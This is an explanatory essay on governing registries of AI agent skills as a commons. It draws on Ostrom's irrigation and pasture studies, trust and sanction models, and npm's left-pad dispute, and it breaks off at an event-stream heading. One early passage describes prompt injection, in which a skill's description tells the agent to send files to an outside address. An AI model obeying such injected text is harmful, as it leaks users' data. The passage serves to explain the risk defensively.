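# Governing community registries of AI agent skills and plugins as a common-pool resource

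## What a registry of agent capabilities is, and whether it is a commons

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and calling web services, and reads the results before the next step. Users extend an agent by installing add-ons that other people have written, which they often find in a registry. A registry is a shared catalogue where publishers list software or agent capabilities, and users or their agents find and install them. A publisher can be a person, an organisation or another agent. The operator is the body that runs a registry and enforces its rules.

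Registries of agent skills and plugins take their design from package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), which programmers have long used to share code, and they have inherited the same problems. One malicious listing can steal passwords from the people who install it, and it makes everyone warier of the others. Fishing grounds and irrigation canals have a similar weakness, since one person's misuse harms the whole group. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found communities that had maintained such resources for centuries under rules they made themselves. People disagree about how far her findings apply to a catalogue of files.

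### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

An agent skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions in ordinary prose. The folder often includes scripts too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (agentskills/agentskills)* lists Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw among the products that have adopted it, so the same folder can work in agents from competing companies.

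Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for handling PDF documents. Its SKILL.md file opens with a name and a short description. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). If the user asks for something that fits the description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md. That file points to two others, including one with directions for filling in forms, which the agent opens only when it needs them. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF, which the agent can run without reading the code. This staged loading keeps the model's context short and lets a skill hold a practically unlimited amount of material. It also means that a user who reads only SKILL.md before installing the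 skill sees only part of what the agent may later read or run.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. It may run on the user's machine or on someone else's. If it runs on someone else's, its owner can change what it does without the user installing anything new. Some products use "plugin" to mean code that extends the agent program itself, while others use it to mean a bundle of skills and MCP servers.

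A user can install a skill with one command. ClawHub, the registry that serves the open-source agent OpenClaw, has a listing titled *Agent Skills (agentskills.io)* for a skill that helps people write other skills. The listing shows a description, an audit result ("Pass") and the command `openclaw skills install agentskills-io`. When the user enters the command, the client program looks up the name on ClawHub, downloads the skill's folder and saves it where the agent keeps its skills. From then on, the agent's system prompt includes the publisher's description of the skill. The user relies on ClawHub's operator to match the name to the right publisher and to have audited the same files that the user received.

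### How a skill differs from a package

Like a package, a skill can do harm when a computer runs its code. It can also call for packages from npm, PyPI and other registries during its own installation, and so take on the weaknesses of each. But a skill also adds text to the agent's context, and that text can be an attack without any script. For example, a description can instruct the model to send certain files to an outside address. Engineers call this prompt injection. Because the agent loads descriptions at every start, the attack can work on a user who installed the skill months ago and forgot about it. It also makes skills harder to check with a scanner, an automated tool that inspects a listing and labels its risk, because the scanner has to assess what sentences mean as well as what code does.

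A skill also acts with whatever permissions the agent has. If the user has let the agent run commands, edit files and use the network, every skill on the machine can do all three. Some formats let a skill list tools that the agent should treat as already approved while the skill is active, so a publisher can ship the approval with the code that needs it. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly by reading the bundled files and checking for instructions that connect the agent to unfamiliar addresses. This is sound advice for a single skill, but few people who install fifty will follow it for each one.

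Some registries let an agent search and install by itself, so the user may never see the listing. The model then picks among the candidates largely by their descriptions, which the publishers write and in which they can easily include the word "official". A programmer choosing a package can ask a colleague or remember a name from an earlier job, whereas an agent mostly has what the registry's search returns.

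### Operators govern as well as host

A registry is a set of servers that store and distribute files. Its operator also has to make rulings, most of which leave someone worse off. The operator decides who owns a name that two publishers claim, whether a publisher may withdraw a version that others depend on, who takes over an abandoned listing, and what happens after someone breaks into an account.

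Registry operators have adopted different policies. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires publishers to prove that they control an internet domain before they use names that match it, while many other registries give a name to whoever asks first. The Rust registry's operators change policy through written proposals that the public can debate. If registries only hosted files, their policies would probably have become similar, as hosting companies' technical practices have.

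A registry operator who sets no rules usually adopts someone else's by default. Many skill registries, for example, are little more than lists of links to GitHub, a code-hosting site. Control of a listing then depends on GitHub's rules on accounts, renaming and password recovery, which GitHub did not write with skills in mind.

### Open access and the governed commons

A common-pool resource is hard to exclude people from, and each person's use leaves less for others. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, place it among four kinds of good. A doughnut is a private good because it is easy to withhold and is gone once someone eats it. A sunset is a public good because nobody can be kept from seeing it and one viewer doesn't spoil it for another. A country club is a club good because it can exclude people, but one member's visit takes little from the rest. An irrigation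 system is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it, and the water one person takes is no longer available to others.

Governments, villages, companies and individuals all own common-pool resources, and Hess and Ostrom report successes and failures under each kind of owner. They find it more useful to ask who holds which of five rights: to enter, to take something out, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell the rights to manage and exclude. In a typical public registry, anyone may browse and install, the operator's staff or volunteers manage and exclude, and only the legal owner can sell those rights. People who hold every right except the right to sell can still have enough reason to look after a resource for the long term, so the volunteers who maintain a registry do not need to own it.

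The case for pessimism comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 asked readers of *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons* to picture a pasture "open to all". A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of −1. With a hundred herdsmen, he gains roughly 1 and loses roughly 0.01. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the grass is gone.

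The reasoning holds for the pasture that Hardin describes, which is open access, meaning that it has no rules on who may graze or how much. Hess and Ostrom object that Hardin wrote as if every jointly owned pasture were like that, when in many real ones a defined group kept strangers off and limited its own members' use. Hardin partly conceded this in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. There he blames ruin on the "unmanaged commons" and notes that some old English pastures survived through stinting, a cap on the number of animals each herdsman could graze. He remained doubtful about large groups. He observes that as a colony of Hutterites, religious farmers in North America who share work and goods, nears 150 people, its members start to contribute less and ask for more because shame loses its force. Any large public registry has far more than 150 participants.

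There was also a theoretical reason to expect failure. Everyone in the group benefits from a set of rules, whether or not they helped to write it, and the same goes for patrols. Herdsmen too selfish to spare the grass ought to be too selfish to draft bylaws or walk the boundary at night. Yet field researchers kept finding communities that did both, and a governed commons is the result. When Ostrom compared the lasting cases with the failures, no particular rule turned up in all the successes. Eight general features did recur, and these are the design principles. A table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, gives them in short form, and Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance*, translated them for shared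 data. For a registry they come out like this:

| Design principle | In a registry |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone can tell who may publish, under which names, and what belongs to the registry. |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to costs | Those who draw most on the registry supply more of its money and labour. |
| 3. Collective choice | Publishers and users can take part in changing the rules. |
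| 4. Monitoring | People who answer to the users check the listings and the publishers' conduct. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A careless first breach brings a warning; grave or repeated breaches bring a ban. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | A publisher who loses a name or a listing can appeal quickly and cheaply. |
| 7. Right to organise | Owners and states let the community make rules, and publishers hold their names securely. |
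| 8. Nested enterprises | Private catalogues, community registries and shared indexes each handle problems of their own scale. |

Ruhaak and colleagues say a community should weigh intent and harm when deciding on sanctions. This matters a lot in a registry, because a badly written script that uploads too much data can look much like one written to steal it.

### The objection that code does not run out

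Downloading a skill leaves it available to everyone else, whereas a fish that one boat lands is gone for the other boats. A collection of skills therefore fails half the test in the definition above. In the essay *Governing a codebase as a commons*, a software developer who uses Ostrom's principles concedes that this "almost kills the whole comparison". *The Knowledge Commons is Different* accepts the analogy between knowledge and older commons but holds that the two are fundamentally different. Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* leaves open how far principles drawn from fisheries and water can apply where reuse has no limit.

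The objection matters because much of the monitoring and punishment in Ostrom's cases enforces limits on taking. If nobody needs to limit downloads, a registry has no use for that enforcement. Limits would also do damage, because extra users report bugs and some become contributors. A registry would then be a public good whose problem is finding someone to pay for it, and a theory about managing fisheries would be of little help.

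Hess and Ostrom grant that digital information generally does not diminish with use, though it is subject to congestion. They respond by dividing information into ideas, artifacts and facilities. For a skill that fills in PDF forms, the idea is the method, the artifact is the folder, and the facility is the registry where people find it. Nobody can wear out the idea, and copies of the folder are free. But a facility such as a library decays unless someone pays for its upkeep. Libraries have also always needed rules about borrowing and scribbling in the margins, and guards to enforce them.

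Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, compared published studies of Wikipedia and the Drupal software community with three open-data projects on road images, alarms at a research facility, and job advertisements. They concluded that the scarce resource is the labour that keeps data accurate and useful. Governance therefore has to encourage use and contribution, whereas a fishery's rules restrain use. This also changes what the principles mean. For example, a boundary in Wikipedia determines who may contribute, since anyone may read it.

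Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Software Sustainability*, similarly argue that free software projects fail when too many people use them and too few maintain them, which they call, following Ostrom and Hess, "collective inaction". They examined 253 young projects on trial at the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Of these, 204 graduated to full membership and 49 retired. Contributors to the projects that graduated discussed rules and policy more actively. This is only weak evidence that governance keeps a project alive, because active projects have more discussion of every kind.

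Four things run out in a registry. Good names are scarce because only one publisher can have the obvious name for a PDF skill. Reviewers' time is limited, so an hour spent on a worthless submission delays a sound one by an hour. Bandwidth and staff cost money, and heavy users draw on both. Users' trust is the least visible of the four and probably the most important. *Governing a codebase as a commons* says that one malicious change can drain trust for everyone, and gives the example of the xz backdoor, a 2024 attack in which a contributor spent years earning the confidence of a small project before planting malicious code in it.

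So the reply succeeds, but people harm a registry mainly by what they put in, which makes pollution a better model than overgrazing. According to Econlib's entry, Hardin described the atmosphere as a "common dump" that each factory uses because others bear most of the damage. A registry with no rules on publishing invites the same conduct.

### A model of trust

A little arithmetic shows how trust can run down like a stock of fish. Suppose that a sound listing is worth v to the user who installs it, that a malicious one costs the user L, and that a share q of all listings is malicious. Suppose too that the user cannot tell them apart. The expected gain from one install is

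(1 − q)v − qL,

which is positive only while q is below v/(v + L). Take v = 10 and L = 5,000. These figures are illustrative, and no measurement lies behind them. The limit is then 10/5,010, or about 0.2%.

In a registry of 10,000 listings, the average install is worth about 0.48 when 19 listings are malicious and slightly less than zero when 20 are. At that point a prudent user stops installing anything, and the publishers of the 9,980 sound listings lose their audience through no fault of their own.

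The thief who added the twentieth listing bears none of that loss, and honest publishers face a milder version of the same incentive. Suppose each listing gets 100 installs a year, and a publisher can cut the chance of a hijack by one percentage point by spending a day securing her account. Her work spares users an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 × 5,010, or 5,010. She gets almost nothing for it, because the thefts would have fallen on her users and the damage to the registry's reputation would have been spread across 10,000 listings, of which hers is one. Hardin's herdsman makes the same calculation, and plenty of honest publishers will skip the work.

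Decline can also lead to further decline. With 19 malicious listings, the registry is still just below the limit. If the publishers of 500 sound listings lose patience and leave, the same 19 make up 0.2% of the remaining 9,500, and the registry crosses the limit without any new attack.

Rules can change the limit as well as the share of malicious listings. A scanner that catches nine in ten malicious listings, with no false alarms, raises the limit to 10/510, or about 2%. Tighter permissions that cap the worst loss at 50 raise it to about 17%. Reliable publisher names let users tell listings apart, so a bad listing mainly hurts its own publisher's reputation. To that extent, trust stops being a common-pool resource.

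Real users install mostly popular listings rather than choosing at random, so one hijacked popular listing can do more harm than fifty obscure malicious ones, and the number of malicious listings is a poor measure of risk. Users also act on the share of listings they believe to be malicious, which may be far from the true share. An operator who publishes every removal can therefore frighten users away from a fairly clean registry, while thefts that go undetected don't deter anyone. An agent that installs skills by itself may never weigh the risk, in which case trust does not collapse when q rises and the thefts continue.

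### Where the analogy is weak

Most users of a registry do not belong to an organized community. Ostrom's irrigators knew one another, depended on the same canal and could attend meetings. Someone who installs a skill may not know that the registry has an operator or a forum for discussing its rules, and some "users" are programs. The few people who publish or volunteer therefore tend to make the collective decisions. Hess and Ostrom expected this kind of problem. The resources in Ostrom's original cases were small and easy to observe, with clear boundaries. The problem mattered a great deal to their users, and their institutions had evolved over a long time. Information often has fuzzy boundaries, a scattered public and several layers of rule-makers, and agent registries are also very young.

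The other weakness is that graduated sanctions depend on offenders wanting to stay. A farmer who takes water out of turn will be on the same canal next year, so a small fine and a neighbour's disapproval can deter him. A thief who opens an account under a false name loses nothing by a warning and can open another account after a ban. Graduated sanctions suit careless publishers, who are a real part of the problem. To stop malicious outsiders, an operator needs barriers to entry, such as identity checks or a delay before a new listing goes live, though these also make publishing harder for honest newcomers.

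### Ownership by a company and regulation by a state

If collective rule-making fits a registry badly, the two older alternatives are ownership by a single firm and ownership by the government. The first economists to model overfishing, in the 1950s, saw no other remedy, and Hardin agreed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the same two options dominate debate about AI. In the market frame, firms own data, models and computing power and trade them under contract. In the state frame, a regulator imposes rules, as the European Union's AI Act does. Garrido-Merchán argues for a third frame, in which the communities that produce and depend on a resource govern it themselves.

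To map that third frame, he sets out a grid that crosses five layers of AI resources (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with eight functions drawn from Ostrom's principles. He places existing institutions in the grid and finds ten recurring types, such as data cooperatives and public computing programmes. Skill registries have no layer of their own but would fit best under knowledge and evaluation. He judges whether a resource is a commons by who makes the decisions, regardless of how easily the resource runs out. By that test, a registry is not a commons if a company sets all the rules, even if its users depend on one another's good conduct. The grid classifies institutions but does not show which of the three frames would serve a registry best.

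The best argument for company ownership comes from the model of trust. An owner who earns money from every install loses all of that income when the share of malicious listings passes the limit, so the owner has a reason to care about the whole catalogue that no single publisher has. But the owner may accept more risk than users would, because the owner stands to lose revenue while users stand to lose their savings. This is especially likely while a registry is growing and each new listing looks like progress. The owner can also change the terms for publishers who have no other registry to use.

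States can prosecute thieves, compel testimony, and make firms pay for harm, which no registry operator can do, but they have less direct knowledge of what happens in a registry. Hess and Ostrom describe developing countries that nationalised forests and waters which villagers had managed, then lacked the money and staff to guard them. The villagers' rules no longer had legal force and nothing effective replaced them, so the state's property became open access in practice. A ministry that took over the vetting of skills could end up in the same position within a month, because publishers can write skills so quickly.

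Hess and Ostrom also point out that no set of property rights works equally well everywhere, and that a modern corporation is a kind of common property. The three answers can be combined. For example, a company could own the servers while publishers vote on the naming rules and the courts deal with theft.

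## How irrigation, pasture and groundwater communities monitor and punish

A registry needs people to watch for misconduct and punish it, whoever owns the registry. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had done both for centuries. Monitoring required few resources, and the fine for a first offense was usually far less than the offender could gain by breaking the rule.

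### Valencia's canals

Farmers near Valencia, Spain, draw water from the Turia River through eight main canals. Most of their farms are smaller than a hectare. Water is usually short, so the farmers along each branch canal take turns, from the head of the canal to the tail. When the water arrives, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round.

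No farmer knows exactly when his turn to take water will come, because that depends on how much the others take. He therefore works near the canal as the water approaches, where he can easily see what the man ahead of him is doing. The man ahead would like to keep his gate open a little longer, and the man behind would like to open his early, but neither can cheat while the other is watching. Paid ditch-riders also patrol the canal. They answer to the syndic, an executive whom the farmers elect and who must himself farm land on that canal.

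Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Its members are the syndics of seven canals. A presiding officer questions the people involved, without lawyers, and the members, except the syndic of the canal involved, decide on the spot under that canal's rules. A farmer can challenge a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic within a week, in front of many other farmers.

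The best record of penalties comes from Castellón, another Spanish irrigation district with similar arrangements, whose surviving books of fines list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get water out of turn, and most of the others were careless acts such as flooding a road. Two-thirds of the offenders were fined only once in the year.

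Ostrom used these books to estimate how often people cheated. Castellón had about 1,000 households, each with roughly 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in all. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers took only about 3% of their chances to steal. Yet officials charged a few pennies at most, although the rules authorised large fines. They varied the sum with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

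Some historians think that Ostrom made Valencia look more stable and democratic than it was. They argue that she treated an ordinary meeting of canal users in 1435, whose minutes happened to survive, as a turning point. They also note that eighteenth-century bylaws confirmed the power of elected oligarchies over the canals. Neither point weakens the evidence from the books of fines, but the second shows that farmers can police one another without having equal power.

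### Mountain commons in Japan and Switzerland

Japanese villages held forests and mountain meadows in common and closed them except on set days. Offences were easy to recognise because anyone on the mountain at another time was breaking the rules. Most of the villages that Ostrom describes hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. A detective dealt quietly with an occasional offender and could demand cash and sake, which he kept. The offender also lost what he had cut, his equipment and his horse, and had to pay the village a fine to get the equipment and horse back. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offence and how readily the offender made amends. In the worst cases the village ostracised or banished him.

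In the village of Hirano, a detective once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetable trellises and believed the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village still fined them, but it more or less conceded that they had a point by asking for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake.

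Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has limited grazing since 1517 with a rule that nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed over the winter. The herdsmen have to count the cows on arrival anyway, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on the number it sends. The official who enforces the limit keeps half of any fine.

### Why watching was cheap and first fines were small

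The rules in these communities made much of the cheating easy to notice. Taking turns at irrigation brought together the two people with the most to gain from cheating, so each could watch the other. Closed seasons made trespassers obvious, and Törbel's cheese-makers would have counted the cows even without a cap on their number. Guards had reason to be diligent because they kept part of the fines, gained prestige from catching offenders, and could lose their posts if they slacked. Farmers might also see violations that a guard missed.

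A farmer who watches his neighbours learns whether they are following the rules, which is useful to him even if nobody else benefits. Ostrom explains why by borrowing an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied why people pay taxes. Levi uses the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" to describe how most taxpayers pay willingly as long as they believe that others are paying too and that the state will catch those who don't. Similarly, an irrigator who sees that every gate along the canal is in order learns that others aren't taking advantage of him while he waits his turn.

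The same idea explains the small fines. Water stolen in a dry season could save a whole crop, and a fine of a few pennies could not outweigh that. But getting caught stopped the theft, damaged the farmer's reputation, and showed him that other thieves would probably get caught too, so he could safely go back to obeying the rules. A heavy fine on a neighbour who stole once in a desperate week would mainly have made him resentful. The people who set the fine also knew that they might need similar leniency one day. Repeat offenders faced higher penalties because they gave everyone else a reason to stop complying.

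A registry has few of these advantages. When an irrigator takes water out of turn, somebody else's field is left dry, but a skill that copies passwords can look and work exactly like one that doesn't. The user with the most to lose often can't see the offence, so the operator has to make conduct visible or find people to inspect the listings. The operator also has to judge intent without knowing the publisher, who may live on another continent and use an invented name.

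### Layers in California's groundwater basins

The farmers on one canal can settle a dispute over a gate, but they can't decide how all the canals should share water during a drought. In Valencia, the syndics decide that at a second meeting after the Thursday court. Swiss villages have limited grazing on their own pastures for centuries, and reports of overgrazing there are rare. Some of the exceptions are pastures that several villages used without common rules.

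The groundwater basins of southern California show how a community can add such a layer. Water producers around Los Angeles pumped from the same basins, and each gained by pumping before the others did. If together they took too much, seawater would seep in and ruin the supply for all of them. They went to court, and in several basins they negotiated limits on pumping. Producers in the neighbouring West and Central Basins also set up a joint district to handle shared problems, such as refilling the aquifers. Each basin's settlement stayed in force beneath the district, an arrangement Ostrom calls nested enterprises.

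Ostrom studied one groundwater basin for her doctorate in the 1960s, while a fellow student, Louis Weschler, studied an adjacent basin with different institutions. Both basins kept seawater out. When a colleague asked in 1981 why she was sure the arrangements still worked, Ostrom had no good answer, so she suggested the question to a doctoral student, William Blomquist. He found the institutions still in place and the basins in much better condition. Because the two basins succeeded with different rules, a registry operator who copies one community's rules may be copying details that don't explain its success.

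In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), Ostrom argues for local bodies whose powers overlap with those of larger ones. Many local groups in parallel can try more rules than a central office, while the larger bodies are better at settling conflicts between groups, gathering scientific knowledge and checking how well each group performs.

### Experiments on talking and punishing

Each of these communities had many rules at once, so it is hard to tell from field cases which rule mattered. Experiments can change one thing at a time. In the basic game, every player gets some tokens each round and divides them between a shared pool and a job that pays a fixed wage. The pool pays well at first, but the return per token falls as the group puts in more.

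For example, suppose that there are eight players, that a token earns 5 in the job, and that the group earns 23X − 0.25X² from putting X tokens in the pool. The players split that return in proportion to their tokens. The group's gain over the wage is then

X(18 − 0.25X),

which peaks at 324 when X is 36, or 4.5 tokens each. Each player gains about 40. But if one player puts in 10 tokens while the others stay at 4.5, her gain rises to about 76. When everyone looks for the best reply to everyone else, they settle at 8 tokens each. The group then gains only 128, about 40% of what it could have had. Above 72 tokens, the pool pays less than the job.

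Ostrom reports that real players who could neither talk nor punish earned on average 37% of the maximum when each had 10 tokens, and −3% when each had 25. The negative figure means the players with 25 tokens would have done better not to use the pool.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, then varied the conditions to test whether people can keep promises without an outside enforcer. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could punish one another repeatedly but could not talk. A third set could talk once and then punish repeatedly. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner concluded that self-governance is possible, and Ostrom later used these experiments to argue against policies that treat people as selfish players who will never cooperate unless forced. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes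 a later study by Ostrom and others in which players gathered tokens in a computer game and, as the title suggests, talking helped more than penalties did.

Penalties may also work differently depending on who chose the rules. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, had 40 groups harvest from a shared pool. Some groups voted on their conservation rules and others had rules imposed on them, and some groups of each kind could fine rule-breakers. Groups that voted and could issue fines cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after the experimenters took the fines away. Groups with imposed rules and fines cooperated least, even less than groups with imposed rules and no fines, and their cooperation fell further once the fines stopped.

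This is a warning for any operator who writes the rules alone and relies on penalties, but the result isn't settled. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, an experiment by Janssen, Ostrom and others, found no significant difference between groups that chose their rules and groups that had them imposed. Those rules divided the resource into private property and did not involve fines, which may explain why the results differ. All of these players had agreed to take part in a study, and none had joined in order to steal from the others.

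### What later field research supports

*The Commons* (Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan, 2023) reviews several decades of research on shared resources. It identifies user participation, monitoring and sanctions as particularly important among the local factors that affect how well a commons works. It also reports that monitoring introduced from outside can work if the users accept it. That is encouraging for registries, which often depend on outside security researchers and will never have users checking every submission.

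Critics objected almost from the start that the design principles leave out politics, culture, justice and the wider setting. Ostrom largely accepted this and developed a much longer framework with scores of additional factors. It fits more cases, but Agrawal and colleagues note that differences in context, definitions and measurement have made it harder to accumulate knowledge across studies. They treat the original principles as a first step. Ostrom herself called the list "quite speculative" in 1990 and declined to say that a commons must have all eight features to last.

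The field research gives registry operators good reason to take monitoring and sanctions seriously, but most of it comes from places where people knew who the offender was.

### When an offender can return under a new name

A Valencian farmer's right to water came with his land, so he could not start again under a new name. Japanese villages gave rights to households, and a household could not split without the village's permission. In Törbel, buying land did not give an outsider grazing rights. Ostrom notes that self-governing groups tend to admit people who live nearby permanently and have a long-term stake in the resource, so exclusion takes away something they can't easily replace.

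Whether a ban deters a publisher who can open another account depends partly on what the new account costs him. Suppose that he can gain g from a malicious listing, that the operator catches him with probability p, and that it then bans his account. He can give up, and lose V, the value of whatever the account would have brought him in future. Or he can get a new identity at cost c and carry on. He will choose whichever is cheaper, so the ban costs him the smaller of the two, and it deters him only if

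p × min(V, c) > g.

Suppose a thief expects to make $500 from a listing. His account's future is worth $2,000 to him, but he can replace the account for $2 in time and trouble. If the operator catches 90% of thieves, the expected cost of a ban is 0.9 × $2, or $1.80, so he goes ahead. Perfect detection would raise that cost only to $2, and making the account more valuable wouldn't raise it at all, because he could still replace it for $2. The ban would deter him only if a new identity cost more than about $556 at 90% detection, or more than $1,000 at 50%.

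An honest publisher with thousands of regular users can also open a new account for $2, but it would start without her users or reputation, which might take years to rebuild. For her, c is therefore very large. If a thief takes over her account, though, banning it destroys her reputation without hurting him.

An operator can change all four variables, within limits:

| Variable | What an operator can do | Where it falls short |
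|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of detection | Add reviewers and scanners, and make it easy to report a listing | Useless on its own while c is close to zero |
| c, the cost of a new identity | Check identities, take a deposit, or restrict new accounts | Honest newcomers bear the same cost |
| V, the value of the account's future | Give established publishers better visibility or faster review | Does not affect a thief who plans one theft and then leaves |
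| g, the gain from an offence | Remove bad listings quickly and limit what a skill may do | A fast theft may finish before anyone notices |

The thief who plans to leave after one theft is the hardest to deter. His V is zero, so no ban can deter him, however expensive a new identity is. The cost of opening his first account can deter him only if it exceeds what he expects to steal.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that some disadvantage for newcomers is hard to avoid. In its model, a large number of players meet repeatedly at random, can change their names at any time, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have earned a reputation. Otherwise, a cheat could return under a new name and be treated as well as an honest newcomer. Friedman and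 Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement in this model can produce significantly more cooperation.

Delays and restrictions on new publishers fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If 100 publishers join a registry and each loses $1,000 to these measures, the 98 honest ones lose $98,000 in total to deter two thieves. That may still be worth it if each theft would hurt thousands of users, but many small publishers will not bother to join. A thief can also get around waiting periods by opening fifty accounts on the same day and letting them all age together.

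An alternative to requiring real names is to limit each person to one account. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that when online services fail to hold people accountable, the cause is usually disposable accounts and rarely anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", at which people turn up in person and each receives one online persona, which need not reveal their name. A banned offender would then lose a persona they couldn't replace. Because people must attend in person, the scheme is awkward for a worldwide registry.

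### Sanctions for contributors without memory

The mechanism also works less well when the publisher is an AI agent, because many agents retain nothing from one session to the next and so can't learn from an earlier warning. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts graduated sanctions to this problem in a set of rules for shared knowledge bases that AI agents write and review.

The penalties start with warnings, followed by limits on how often the agent may contribute, suspension of its privileges, and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count far more towards a penalty than poor content does. The agent, or the person or company responsible for it, can look up its current status, and ignorance of that status is no defence. For the more severe penalties, the system notifies whoever runs the agent, who may pause it and fix the fault.

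Johnson distinguishes deterrence from containment. Deterrence works on agents that remember and owners who pay attention, because they can anticipate the next penalty. Containment is for the rest. A limit on contributions slows the harm an agent can do, and a suspension stops it from using the privileges it has abused, whether or not it understands why. The system therefore has to enforce every penalty itself, whereas a canal guard could tell a farmer to close his gate and rely on him to remember.

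The rules also allow for agents that have malfunctioned. Seemingly random errors suggest a software fault, while errors that consistently favour one outcome suggest an attacker. The system gives a faulty agent less weight in votes and sends its contributions to a low-priority queue, but doesn't count the errors as offences. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, the ordinary penalties apply.

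Here too, new agents face restrictions. They start with the smallest possible voting weight, cannot review other agents' work, and have their contributions checked more closely. Johnson concedes that this is weak protection against a patient attacker, because creating an agent costs almost nothing and enough small votes can outweigh the trusted reviewers. He suggests remedies including limits on creating identities and a registration cost for whoever runs the agents, both of which raise c.

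Johnson tested part of the design in a simulation with 100 simple programs standing in for AI agents, some honest and others lazy, faulty or malicious. Under moderate attack, 82.6% of the entries the full system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a plain majority vote. When only a quarter of the agents were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding votes until the count was over helped most, adding more than 8 percentage points in both settings, because it stopped agents from copying the most respected voter.

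The penalties remain untested, because no agent in any run committed enough offences to trigger even the lowest one. The results were identical when Johnson removed the penalties. The voting system may have stripped bad agents of influence before they could offend often enough, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. Johnson suggests longer runs and stricter thresholds to find out which.

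## npm: name disputes, withdrawn packages and stolen accounts

npm, the main registry for JavaScript, is the largest package registry in the world, and its rules on publishing come close to open access. Anyone can open an account and publish without review, whereas Debian's maintainers check packages first. Until July 2026, a new release was available within seconds. GitHub puts the volume at more than 30,000 packages a day. A company called npm, Inc. ran the registry until 2020, when GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, bought it. GitHub (2020) promised that the public registry would always be free.

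Most JavaScript packages rely on other packages, which rely on others in turn. When a programmer installs one, npm's client program fetches all of them, so few people know whose code they are running. A single publisher can therefore disrupt thousands of projects whose owners have never heard of him.

### Left-pad and the right to withdraw a package

In early 2016, the messaging company Kik wanted the package name "kik", which the programmer Azer Koçulu was already using. They couldn't agree, so Kik asked npm to decide. npm's policy was to give users the package they would expect. The messaging app had more than 200 million users, and npm's staff thought that a substantial number of people who typed `npm install kik` would be confused to get code unrelated to the app, so they gave Kik the name. Koçulu's existing versions would have stayed available, and Kik would have published its own under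 a new version number.

Koçulu responded by withdrawing all 273 of his packages without warning. InfoQ (2016) quotes his complaint that npm was "someone's private land". One of the packages was left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March, projects that depended on it began to fail, and npm recorded hundreds of failures a minute.

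Within ten minutes, another programmer, Cameron Westland, had published an identical package under the same name. npm's rules allowed this but did not let him reuse an old version number, so he called it 1.0.0. Several popular tools kept failing because they relied on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3. npm's staff eventually restored 0.0.3 from a backup, which they had never done before. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

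The damage came from a rule that let publishers withdraw a package at any time, however many people depended on it. npm pointed out afterwards that its ruling on the name had not broken anything. Another rule let anyone claim an abandoned name, so an attacker could have replaced left-pad with malware before Westland claimed it. Volunteers quickly took over the other 272 names, sometimes with dummy packages, to keep attackers out.

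The following week, npm began letting publishers withdraw a version on their own only if it was less than 24 hours old. To remove an older version, they had to ask the support staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other people's installations. If a package was removed completely, npm put a placeholder in its place so that nobody could take the name without approval.

npm's current rules let a publisher withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The download limit partly protects companies that use a package in private software, which npm can't see when it counts dependents. A publisher who doesn't qualify can deprecate the package instead, which leaves it available but shows a warning to everyone who installs it.

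These limits apply to publishers, not to the operator. In January 2018, npm's staff mistakenly removed a user and blocked all 102 of his packages, which again broke many people's installations, as npm acknowledged in its *Incident report* (2018).

### Event-stream and the new maintainer

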